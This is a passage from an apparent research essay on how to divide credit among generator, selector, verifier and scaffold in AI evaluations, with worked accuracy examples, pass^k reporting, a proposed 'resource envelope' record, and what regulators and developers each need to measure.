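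A similar problem arises with a generator and a selector. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, writes the chance of returning a right answer to a problem as

returned-answer accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy,

where selection accuracy is the chance of choosing a right answer when there is at least one among the candidates. Suppose that a better generator raises coverage from 60% to 90%, and a better selector raises selection accuracy from 50% to 80%. Together they raise returned-answer accuracy from 30% to 72%. How much of this 42-point gain comes from the generator depends on which improvement we count first:

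| Order | Gain from the generator | Gain from the selector |
|---|---|---|
| Generator first | 15 points | 27 points |
| Selector first | 24 points | 18 points |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each part's contribution over the possible orders of adding the parts, and would give the generator 19.5 points and the selector 22.5. This is a reasonable convention for dividing a payment, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed on its own, because each improvement is worth more when the other is already in place. The earlier accounting in bits avoids this problem by adding logarithms, but it depends on the choice of baseline.

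In extreme cases, dividing the credit makes little sense. Removing either the model, which writes the proofs, or the checker, which certifies them, reduces the number of certified proofs to zero, so a removal test would give each of them all the credit. Researchers can still describe what each part did and measure the effect of replacing it with a better or worse one.

### Drawing the boundary for a purpose

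If there is no unique division of credit, the best place to draw the boundary depends on what somebody wants to know.

A user without a verifier needs to know how often the returned answer is right. For this purpose, the system consists of the model, the sampler and whatever selection method comes with the product, and an answer key held by researchers is irrelevant. More attempts can even be a poor use of money. In an example by Emadi, each candidate is right 20% of the time, and the user can afford either ten candidates with a cheap selector or six with a better one:

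| Option | Coverage | Selection accuracy | Returned-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates, cheap selector | 89% | 65% | 58% |
| Six candidates, better selector | 74% | 95% | 70% |

Someone who looked only at coverage would choose the worse system.

Some users also need the system to be right every time. Ríos-García and colleagues therefore report the probability that all k attempts succeed, written pass^k. If a system succeeds on half of its attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 3% chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). In the two hardest fields they tested, pass^k fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

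A developer deciding what to train has to assess the parts of the system separately. If coverage is high but returned-answer accuracy is low, the model already produces right answers, and the developer can improve selection or use RLVR to make those answers more frequent. If coverage is close to zero at any number of samples practical for training, RLVR has almost nothing to reward. The developer may then need easier problems or worked solutions from a stronger model. The developer can legitimately use the answer key in this test because it will be available during training.

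The developer and the user also need different kinds of comparison. Emadi distinguishes controlled comparisons, which change one part and hold the rest fixed, from deployment comparisons, which let each system use its own best set-up. The developer needs a controlled comparison to tell whether a new model is a better generator. A deployment comparison can show the user which product to buy, but not whether the model is responsible for the difference.

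A regulator has to consider people who may have their own verifier. At the illustrative success rate of one in 500, a model is almost useless to someone who can't recognise the right answer, but someone who can easily check each attempt has an 87% chance of finding a right answer within 1,024 attempts. For harmful tasks whose answers are easy to check, large-sample coverage is the more relevant measure, even though it would mislead an ordinary buyer. The regulator should still use a realistic number of attempts. If checking means trying something in the real world, and each failure is expensive or likely to attract attention, coverage at 1,024 attempts greatly overstates the risk.

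Riegler and colleagues argue that regulators now focus too much on the model. Their example is from June 2026, when the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. By Anthropic's account, the reason was a finding about how a model behaved when prompted in a particular way on a particular task. Riegler and colleagues point out that this finding was about a system, and that people disagreed about how much the model added to what other public models could already do.

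They conclude that restricting a model can be necessary but isn't enough, and that whoever controls a system and can foresee its behaviour should have to assess it. That is often the scaffold's builder. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and they argue that scaffold builders don't clearly fit any of these roles.

This is a good argument for testing systems, but models still need testing. A regulator who waits until somebody has built a dangerous scaffold may be too late, particularly if anyone can download the model. It makes sense to test a model with the best scaffold and verifier that a determined person could plausibly obtain, and to report the result as a property of that combination. Repeating the test with a weaker public model in the same scaffold would show how much the new model adds.

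### What to report

Emadi proposes that each study publish a "resource envelope", a record of what produced its score. The full version has nine fields, including development costs and the rule for stopping. For the question of credit, a shorter record is enough. The table fills it in for the Blocksworld loop and for the AIME test by Yue and colleagues:

| Item | Long Blocksworld problems | AIME 2024 |
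|---|---|---|
| Model | o1-preview | Qwen2.5-7B, a base model |
| Sampler | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 |
| Budget | Seven rounds of feedback, about $139 for 110 problems | 1,024 attempts per problem |
| Verifier | A program that checks plans | The answer key |
| Who has the verifier at use | Anyone with a formal description of the puzzle | Only someone who already knows the answer |
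| Coverage | 98.2% | 77% (23 of 30 problems) |
| Returned-answer accuracy | 98.2% | Needs a separate test without the key |

Of the two coverage figures, a user can learn what to expect only from the one for Blocksworld, though the AIME figure is still useful as evidence about the generator. Emadi similarly holds that researchers may use an answer key to measure assisted ability if they label the result clearly.

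The record should include help that comes before the final selection. Emadi filled in an envelope for a study by Snell and colleagues (2025), which found that a better strategy for using computation could match the accuracy of best-of-n selection with up to four times less computation. The study measured returned-answer accuracy, so it avoided the most common problem. But one version used the answer key to help sort the test questions by difficulty before the system decided how to use its computation. The comparison of computation also left out the 2,048 samples per question used to estimate difficulty.

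For agents, the record should also describe the scaffold and its tools, and state what share of the answers came from code that didn't call the model. For proofs and other discoveries, it should give the number of problems the system attempted. Solving 377 problems is impressive either way, but the success rate would be 75% if the system had attempted 500 problems and less than 4% if it had attempted 10,000.
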